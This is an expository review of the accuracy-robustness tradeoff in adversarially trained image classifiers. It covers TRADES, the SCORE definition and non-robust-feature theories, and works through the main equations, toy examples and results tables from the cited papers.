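The tradeoff depends on how narrow the intervals are. If they are at least 4ε wide, each input up to 2ε to the left of a label change can be paired with the input 2ε to its right. Their balls share the midpoint, so any classifier fails under attack on at least one of the two. The failures therefore cover a length of at least 2ε around each label change. The Bayes-optimal classifier fails only within ε of either side of each change, which is also a length of 2ε. At these widths, it therefore has both the lowest possible natural error and the lowest possible robust error. Its boundary error can still be close to 50%, so a large boundary error is not by itself evidence of a tradeoff.

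Hongyang Zhang, the paper's first author, later worked with Yang and colleagues on the measurements showing that images of different classes in standard data sets are much further apart than the intervals in this example.

### From two errors to a training loss

Training can't minimize either error directly, because a count of mistakes doesn't change when the weights move slightly. Zhang and colleagues replace both counts with a smooth loss. With two classes, let the label Y be −1 or +1, and let the score f(X) be positive when the classifier predicts +1. The prediction is correct when f(X)Y is positive. The loss φ is large when this product is negative and small when it is positive.

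The natural error is the easier part to bound. For common losses, such as the logistic loss, an older theorem limits how far the natural error can exceed the Bayes-optimal error. The limit is a function, $\psi^{-1}$, of how far the average loss exceeds its minimum.

For the boundary error, the proof first drops the condition that the clean answer is right, which can only increase the count. What remains is the share of inputs whose answer changes somewhere in the ball. When the answer changes, f(X) and f(X′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is at least 1. The average of φ is therefore at least as large as the share of changed answers. Together, the two steps give

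$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}_\phi^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'}\,\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big),$$

where the stars mark the lowest possible values and λ is any positive number.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved for all distributions at once. They also checked it on MNIST by training a network to tell 1 from 3. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

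For more than two classes, the usual version of TRADES minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(X),Y) + \beta \max_{X'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(X')\big)\Big],$$

where L is the cross-entropy and β = 1/λ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities P and Q is $\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/Q_i)$. It is zero when they are identical and about 0.23 when P is 90% and 10% and Q is 60% and 40%. The second term does not use the label, so a network can also learn from unlabeled images. The attack starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image, since the divergence has no slope at the image itself.

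The theorem's guarantee no longer holds for this version, because the proof requires a penalty of at least 1 whenever the answer changes, and the KL divergence between 52%/48% and 48%/52% is only 0.003. In the alternating example, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 52% everywhere has a TRADES loss of 0.673 at β = 6, lower than the 0.693 for a classifier that always gives each label 50%. The first classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can change every one of its answers, so a small KL penalty doesn't ensure a small boundary error.

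### What β does

A larger β puts more weight on keeping predictions constant within the ball. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST with different values of β. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under PGD, with ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, boundary error | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
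|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy as β increases. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and improves robust accuracy by about 18 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and improves robust accuracy by only 1. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

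With a larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered TRADES's clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. These scores are now out of date, since AutoAttack later reduced the 56.61% to 53.08% and the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison average 93.65% clean accuracy.

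TRADES is still in use. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, sets β to 6 in all its TRADES experiments. The split has also influenced work on predicting numbers instead of classes. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) defines an adversarial risk closely related to the TRADES objective, in which the attacker doesn't know the outcome the model has to predict.

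However, TRADES is not consistently better than adversarial training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues trained networks with both methods using the same code and tested them with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had about 3 points less clean accuracy and about 1 point more robust accuracy than one trained with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, TRADES was worse on both measures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a larger network had 3.4 points more clean accuracy with TRADES and almost the same robust accuracy.

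### Invariance and equivariance

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the tradeoff on the definition of robustness used in training. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probabilities of the classes at x and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the network's. They write the usual adversarial risk as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

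This compares the network's prediction at the perturbed input x′ with the truth at the original input x. It is lowest when the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, a property called local invariance. But if the true probabilities change within the ball, even a network that matches them exactly has a positive risk. Pang and colleagues therefore propose the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which uses the truth at x′ instead:

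$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

SCORE is zero, its minimum, when a model predicts the true probabilities. Pang and colleagues call this ideal local equivariance, because the prediction changes with the true probabilities.

For example, suppose two equally common inputs are within ε of each other. The images at the first input are 90% cats and 10% dogs, and those at the second are 60% cats and 40% dogs. The table shows the network's best "cat" probabilities for each objective.

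| Objective | Probability of cat at the first input | Probability of cat at the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 60% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 78.5% | 72.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Usual adversarial risk | 75% | 75% |
| SCORE | 90% | 60% |

TRADES also favors invariance, but less strictly. Labels that no longer fit a perturbed image cause the same distortion, because the usual risk applies the first input's 90% to the second input.

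In this example, though, the distortion doesn't affect accuracy, because "cat" is the best answer at both inputs under every objective. Accuracy suffers only if the distortion changes which class the network ranks as likelier. If the second input showed cats only 40% of the time, minimizing the usual risk would give a predicted probability of 65% for "cat" at both inputs. The network would then answer "cat" at the second input, where "dog" is likelier, and its clean error would be 35% instead of the minimum possible 25%.

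### Squared error in place of KL divergence

SCORE is hard to minimize because nobody knows the true probabilities at a perturbed image. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how these probabilities change with the image, but the estimates were too noisy. They turned to a bound instead. If a true distance measure replaces the KL divergence in both risks, then

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{usual}} - C| \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{SCORE}} \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{usual}} + C,$$

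where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence doesn't satisfy.

In the example with 90% and 60%, if the distance is the difference in the probability of "cat", then C = 0.3. Predicting the true probabilities gives a usual risk of 0.3 and a SCORE of 0. Predicting 75% at both inputs lowers the usual risk to 0.15 but raises SCORE to 0.15. Once the usual risk falls below C, lowering it further raises SCORE.

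Pang and colleagues tentatively suggest that this explains robust overfitting. But excessive smoothing of this kind would occur even with unlimited data, whereas robust overfitting is a growing gap between the robust error on training images and on new ones.

Based on this theory, they replaced the KL divergence with squared error, the sum of the squared differences between two sets of probabilities. The table compares the two losses under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last four rows use TRADES with a million synthetic training images, and β = 3 for the squared-error networks.

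| Data set and network | KL: clean | KL: robust | Squared error: clean | Squared error: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, adversarial training | 82.46% | 48.39% | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47% | 49.14% | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.97% | 60.73% | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 86.94% | 63.58% | 89.01% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.18% | 30.81% | 63.66% | 31.08% |
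| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.46% | 33.49% | 65.56% | 33.05% |

With TRADES, squared error raised clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points and hardly changed robust accuracy. The larger networks trained for half as many epochs as the KL baselines.

Part of the gain may come from the choice of β. At β = 6, the smaller CIFAR-10 network had 86.64% clean and 60.78% robust accuracy with squared error, barely better than the KL baseline. Most of the improvement appeared only at lower β. The published tables don't vary β for the KL version, so a lower value might have helped it too.

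These results also don't show that equivariance helped. Squared error still compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the original image's label or prediction, so it favors invariance just as the KL divergence does. In the example with 90% and 60%, adversarial training with squared error also gives 75% at both inputs. True distances, to which the first bound applies directly, performed worse. With the $\ell_1$ distance, clean accuracy never exceeded about 70%.

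A simpler explanation is that squared error can't exceed 2, while the KL divergence has no upper limit. Pang and colleagues note that KL gradients may concentrate on examples the network hasn't learned. If so, squared error would reduce the influence of the hardest images, much as softer labels do.

### Outputs that change in proportion

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, also object to excessive consistency. They measured how far an attack moved the scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and found that the scores moved less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They conclude that training makes the network too insensitive to perturbations of the images where the attack succeeds. But an image near the decision boundary needs only a small change in its scores to flip the answer, so the same pattern could arise even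 if the network were not too insensitive.

The method adds a penalty to an existing form of adversarial training. The penalty applies to any difference between the change in scores from the clean image to the halfway point and the change from there to the perturbed image. The scores should then change steadily between the two images.

With TRADES and a ResNet-18, the penalty raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 55.39% to 57.50% and robust accuracy from 24.51% to 25.05%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 0.35 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.15. With adversarial training instead of TRADES, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.28 points and robust accuracy by 1.26. These improvements are modest and don't establish that networks should respond more to perturbations. The penalty favors steady change but doesn't require any change, since a network whose scores stay constant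 also satisfies it perfectly.

### What remains with unlimited data

SCORE removes the tradeoff only on average over the true distribution. Pang and colleagues concede that a limited training set can still produce a tradeoff, and one appears in their demonstration with six training examples.

Another of their assumptions weakens the case against the usual risk. To justify testing with ordinary robust accuracy, they assume that the most probable class stays the same throughout each ball, even if its probability changes. With two classes, unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, minimizing the usual risk would then not reduce clean accuracy. All the inputs that an attacker can move to a given point would have the same likelier class, so if the classifier gave that class a probability below 50% there, raising it above 50% would lower the loss for every one of them. The best classifier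 would therefore give distorted probabilities but choose the right classes. If the assumption holds, the measured drop in accuracy must come from limited data, limited networks or imperfect training, and not from the definition alone.

If the likelier class can change within a ball, minimizing the usual risk can reduce clean accuracy even with infinite data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for one family of problems. Except in a special case, the clean error of the classifier that minimizes the usual risk exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by a constant amount for any ε above zero.

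Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound the size of this effect for two classes. They take the classifier with the lowest robust error among all possible classifiers and measure how far its decision regions are from the Bayes-optimal ones. The distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The theorem assumes that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other with distance from the boundary.

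The loss in accuracy shrinks even faster. Near a smooth boundary, the two classes are almost equally likely, so misclassifying a strip of width ε adds an error of order at most ε². Halving ε would cut this bound to about a quarter.

Their result for finite data is much less useful for images. It needs a number of examples that grows like $(1/\epsilon)^{Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, that number has roughly 7,000 to 14,000 digits, depending on $C$. The theorem doesn't prove that so many examples are necessary, but it can't explain what happens with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

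### When the user needs a stable answer

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) compare the model's prediction with the original label, as usual, but count only perturbations that leave the true class probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the truth depends only on the first of two input values, while a linear classifier gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The restricted attacker can change only the second value, so in the $\ell_2$ norm it can move the classifier's score only 60% as far as an unrestricted attacker can. It could not affect a classifier that ignored the second value. As with SCORE, this measure does not penalize a classifier that matches the truth. But the measure excludes a perturbation that lowers the true probability of "cat" from 90% to 60%, even though the right answer is still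 "cat". Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat the measure as a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the ordinary robust error as an upper bound.

The right definition depends on what the user wants to know. SCORE suits someone who wants to know what the altered picture shows, but not the operator of a filter for banned images, who needs to know what the picture showed before someone altered it. In the alternating example, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a SCORE of zero, even though an attacker can change its answer on every input.

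A change in the predicted probabilities can matter even when the more likely class stays the same. For example, a system might accept only answers with at least 80% confidence. An attacker could then get an accepted image rejected by altering it so that the network correctly lowers its confidence from 90% to 60%.

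## Features that predict the class but are easily reversed

Another explanation of the tradeoff concerns the patterns a network uses to recognize a class. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the class on clean data but that an attacker can reverse with a perturbation no larger than ε. Ordinary training uses any such pattern that helps, while adversarial training discourages its use. On this account, adversarial training loses the accuracy those patterns contributed, and more data would not restore it.

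### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that this can happen in an invented problem. Two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, are equally common, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

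The first number usually equals the label. The others are weak features, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with a mean shifted slightly toward the label and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose p = 0.95, η = 0.2 and there are 225 weak features. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 58% of the time. But the average of all 225 has a mean of 0.2y and a standard deviation of 1/√225, or about 0.067. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for $x_1$ alone.

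An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.4, which is 2η, can't change the sign of $x_1$, which is always 1 or −1 before the attack. But shifting every weak feature by 0.4 toward the wrong class moves the mean of their average from 0.2y to −0.2y, so the average has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. Each shift is small compared with the feature's own spread, but all 225 move the average in the same direction. If the limit were 0.1, the average would still have the correct sign 93% of the time.

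### Why no classifier can have both

The theorem covers every possible classifier, not just these two. If ε is at least 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it.

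For the proof, let $e_r$ be the classifier's clean error on examples where $x_1$ is right, and $e_w$ its clean error where $x_1$ is wrong. The total clean error is $p\,e_r + (1-p)\,e_w$. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η toward the wrong class. An example of class +1 with $x_1 = +1$ then has the weak features of class −1, so it looks exactly like a clean example of class −1 whose $x_1$ happens to be wrong. Answering "+1" is correct for the perturbed example and a mistake for the clean one. The classifier therefore gets these perturbed examples right only as often as it gets the clean ones wrong, which is $e_w$. The same argument applies to examples where $x_1$ was wrong to begin with, so the accuracy under this attack is

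$$p\,e_w + (1-p)\,e_r \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(p\,e_r + (1-p)\,e_w\big).$$

The inequality holds because p is at least one half. Since $x_1$ is wrong on 5% of the examples, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, for instance, can misclassify at most a fifth of those 5%. It therefore correctly classifies at most a fifth of the perturbed examples that look like those where $x_1$ is wrong.

This is the two-point proof of Stutz and colleagues with distributions in place of points. Inputs that look alike have different labels, in a ratio of 95 to 5, and a robust classifier has to predict the more common label. But here the conflict doesn't require any two training examples to be close. The chance that two examples of opposite classes have overlapping perturbation balls is less than 1 in $10^{86}$, because all 225 weak features would have to match to within 0.8. A training set drawn from this problem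 would easily pass the separation test that Yang and colleagues applied to CIFAR-10, but no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a gap between all possible inputs of the two classes, and Gaussian distributions have no gap between them.

### What training does with weak features

Tsipras and colleagues also analyze a linear classifier trained in this setting with the support vector machine loss, which penalizes examples on or near the wrong side of the boundary. They assume that η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training then gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies equal p.

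A weight w on a weak feature moves the score toward the correct class by wη on average, while an attacker can move it back by wε. If ε is larger than η, the attack can outweigh the feature's average contribution, so adversarial training drops features whose correlation with the label is below ε.

They looked for this threshold in real images by training linear classifiers to tell the MNIST digits 5 and 7 apart. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels above a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, without adversarial examples. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, as the theory predicts.

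Experiments with deep networks give less direct evidence. When the training set was small, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. This suggests that a shortage of data isn't the whole explanation, because a shortage should hurt most when data are scarcest. It fits the weak-feature account, since a network needs many examples to learn how each weak feature correlates with the class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mixed training, which includes clean images in each batch, had 84.72% clean and 37.56% robust accuracy, compared with 79.57% and 41.93% for adversarial training.

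### Training sets built from one kind of feature

The invented problem contains non-robust features by design. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) set out to show that photographs contain them too. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of −1 and +1, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive, and robust if this average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image to make it as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The scaled average of the 225 weak features in the example has a usefulness of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for $x_1$. Under attack, these figures fall to −0.95 and 0.50.

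To build a training set with only robust features, they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took another training image at random and altered it until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the first image. They gave the result the first image's label. Any pattern the robust network ignores is left over from the random starting image and is therefore unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second set the same way, using an ordinary network as the filter. They then used ordinary training to fit new networks to each set and tested them on the original test images, with perturbations measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

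| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust-feature set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The robust-feature set made an ordinarily trained network far more robust, though much less so than adversarial training did. Clean accuracy fell by 10 points, probably mostly because the images were artificial rather than because they lacked the non-robust features. Training on the control set, which kept the features that an ordinary network uses, also lowered accuracy by almost 8 points.

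In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each image, applied a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, every resulting image looks mislabeled. The new class was random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, so that every cat, say, became a "deer" and every dog became a "frog". They then trained networks on these images and evaluated them on the original test set, with its original labels.

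| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward a class set by rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set for the last row, pictures that look like cats to a person are labeled "deer". A network that learned from visible content would call cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. The trained network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applies to unaltered photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain such features.

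These experiments show that non-robust features exist and generalize, but not how much accuracy a network loses without them. If the robust features in a photograph already identify its class, a network can ignore the others without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem of this kind, in which ordinary training learns a fragile classifier and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Non-robust features can also mislead ordinary networks on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies test images where this happens and where robust networks do better.

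### A correct label with evidence against it

Non-robust features can cause a different kind of label conflict. Suppose an attack adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat, and in clean photographs this pattern occurs mostly with dogs. A person still sees a cat, so the label copied from the original photograph is correct. But the network is trained on the same pattern with the label "dog" in clean photographs of dogs and "cat" in the perturbed one. This conflict can arise even if no dog photograph lies near the cat photograph. Adversarial training resolves it by making the network ignore the pattern, and the network then misclassifies the clean dog photographs that it could recognize only by that pattern.

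In the 225-feature example, the evidence against a copied label can be very strong. Suppose an example of class +1 has $x_1 = +1$ and its weak features average −0.2 after the attack. Only about 3 in 10 million clean inputs that look like this belong to class +1, so the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts −1 with near certainty. SCORE, the measure that Pang and colleagues propose, would count that prediction as correct, but training still uses the label +1.

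The copied label is therefore wrong by the statistics of the clean data, even though a person looking at the picture would call it right. This matters for methods that soften labels. Matching the labels to the clean-data statistics would remove the conflict, but it would also train the network to predict the class the attacker intends. If the labels instead matched human judgment, they would still say "cat" and the loss of accuracy would remain.

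### Robust classifiers that are too complex to learn

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) suggests that accurate and robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to recognize images robustly, but that they are more complex than the ones researchers train. Nakkiran also constructs a problem where this is provably true.

Each input is a list of 22,500 values, all either 1 or −1, and each value matches the label with a probability of 51%. The sign of their sum predicts the label correctly 99.87% of the time. An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can move the sum by 11,250, while its average size is only 450, so the attack always succeeds. A slightly more complex classifier avoids this tradeoff by first rounding every value back to 1 or −1, which undoes the attack completely and keeps accuracy at 99.87% with or without it. No linear classifier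 can do this rounding. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a substantial robust error here, and that among classifiers that add up some subset of the values, a clean error near zero forces a robust error near 100%.

In another construction, the gap between ordinary and robust classifiers is very large. The input is a string of bits plus one number no larger than ε. The label is a function of the bits that takes exponentially long to compute, but the extra number also encodes it. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that number, while a robust classifier has to compute the function because an attacker can erase the number.

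Rounding fails in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues because a weak Gaussian feature that has moved by 0.4 still looks ordinary. In Nakkiran's problem, a value of 0.5 never occurs naturally, so a flexible enough classifier can tell that someone has tampered with the input. Nakkiran's objection therefore applies to photographs only if some classifier that can be trained in practice could recognize perturbed photographs as unnatural. Larger networks do tend to be both more accurate and more robust, which slightly supports the objection. But Yang and colleagues found that a standard network could classify virtually all CIFAR-10 test images robustly when it was trained on them, so lack of capacity does not prevent robustness on a fixed set of images.

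Tsipras and colleagues answered the argument from human vision by noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. The small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues is consistent with this. It estimated human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at about 90%, while ordinary networks reach about 95% on clean ones. Human vision is evidence that 90% robust accuracy is possible, but it provides little evidence about the last few percentage points, which are the ones in dispute.

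### Bugs as well as features

In 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with replies from Ilyas and colleagues. Three are relevant to the tradeoff.

The perturbations might have carried traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on the relabeled CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. When trained on the randomly relabeled set, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the original test set, so part of the 63.3% could come from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) When trained on the set relabeled by rule, it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing. The result for the rule-based set is therefore more trustworthy, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and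 Author Responses*, say they designed that set partly to rule out such leakage.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust, even though neither part is both predictive and fragile. Engstrom and colleagues concede this but reply that such mixtures can't explain their experiment. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the altered data would associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail the test.

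*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presented the most important challenge. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still classified the input correctly. The new perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with them, accuracy on the original test set was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with PGD. These perturbations exploited quirks of one network and contained nothing that a network could learn from.

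Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier resists changes of up to 0.9, but a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The ResNet was robust after one epoch and became fragile while memorizing the wrong labels.

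Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the quirks will not remove those. That is a fair defense of their thesis, but the accuracy-robustness tradeoff depends on what proportion come from useful features, because removing a useful feature can reduce accuracy on clean images, while removing a quirk does not.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated those proportions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of each network from different starting points and measured how much a successful attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. They compared this change with the difference between clean images of the two classes involved. An example counts here as a bug if it changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of that difference.

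For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of the successful attacks at 3/255 were bugs, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. When the attacker can change the image enough, the attack almost always changes something that all the copies use. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6% were still bugs at 8/255, and the share fell to 3.5% at 32/255. However, the copies have the same architecture and training, so they might share some quirks, which the method would count as features.

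Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights, rather than its images, change slightly. At 3/255, it cut the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013, about 3/255, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051, about 13/255. An earlier study had found that sharpness-aware minimization gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy. These results suggest that protecting a network against bugs sacrifices little clean accuracy, and that the tradeoff comes from making the features harder to reverse. This is some of the best evidence for the feature explanation, although it covers only two training methods.

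### Doubts about whether the features are real

Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabeling experiments and got similar results, with 62.0% accuracy for random classes and 33.4% for classes set by rule. Their robust-feature dataset gave weaker results. An ordinary network trained on it had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

They then used that network as a filter to build another training set. The new images looked like those from an ordinary network's filter, so the network relied on fragile features even though its own training images came from a robust one. They argue that the patterns robust networks use are made of smaller, fragile patterns, which an ordinary network can pick out individually. If so, whether a feature is robust depends on how a network computes it, and cleaning up the images can't guarantee robustness.

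Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are really useful. They argue that a useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. Besides ordinary classification, they tested three methods that learn from images without labels, by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. Each method learned from training sets filtered to keep either robust or non-robust features. They then trained a linear classifier on the method's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with unfiltered images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 with the robust-feature set and 0.307 with the non-robust one. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between methods of learning.

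Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one method of learning. Their evidence is good, but it barely weakens the explanation of the tradeoff, because clean accuracy measures labeled classification, and the shortcuts help with that task. If a shortcut correctly classifies new photographs, a network that must give it up loses clean accuracy, whether or not the pattern is considered real. Their results do challenge the broader claim that adversarial examples come from the data alone.

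### How training chooses between features

If an image contains both kinds of feature, it isn't obvious why ordinary training should prefer the fragile kind. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, answer this for a small network with two layers. They divide each image into patches. Every class has one robust pattern u and one non-robust pattern v, and each patch contains one of them plus random noise:

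$$x_{\text{patch}} = \alpha u + \text{noise} \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{\text{patch}} = \beta v + \text{noise}$$

The robust pattern, such as a cat's ears, is strong but appears in few patches, while the non-robust pattern, such as a texture, is about as faint as the noise but appears in many. In the simulation, one patch has the robust pattern with strength 2, and 15 patches have the non-robust pattern with strength 1.

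Early in training, the weight on each pattern grows at a rate proportional to its square times the sum of the pattern's cubed strengths over the patches. That sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust pattern and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one. Because the rate depends on the square of the weight, a modest lead widens quickly. If both weights start at the same size, the robust one has only about doubled by the time the non-robust one becomes very large. The network then classifies the training images almost perfectly, and the loss is so close to zero that further training barely increases the robust weight. Li and Li prove that, for large enough patches, ordinary training ends with almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. To fool the network, an attacker only has to replace each faint pattern with that of another class.

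Adversarial training starts the same way. But once the network relies on the non-robust pattern, the attack cancels that pattern in every patch, because ε is at least about as large as β. The pattern's weight then stops growing. The attack can only weaken the robust pattern, whose weight keeps growing and eventually dominates. By the theorem, the network then has almost perfect robust accuracy. In the simulation, clean accuracy was perfect early on, but robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150, when the robust weights began to rise.

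Li and Li looked for the same behavior in real networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used Ilyas and colleagues' filtering method to build robust and non-robust versions of each data set, and tested networks on both throughout training. Ordinary training led to higher accuracy on the non-robust version, and adversarial training to higher accuracy on the robust one. The results agree with the theory only qualitatively, and the proof covers a two-layer network and a one-step attack, as Li and Li acknowledge. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that non-robust features may also be dropped because they interfere with the other features a network stores in the same limited space.

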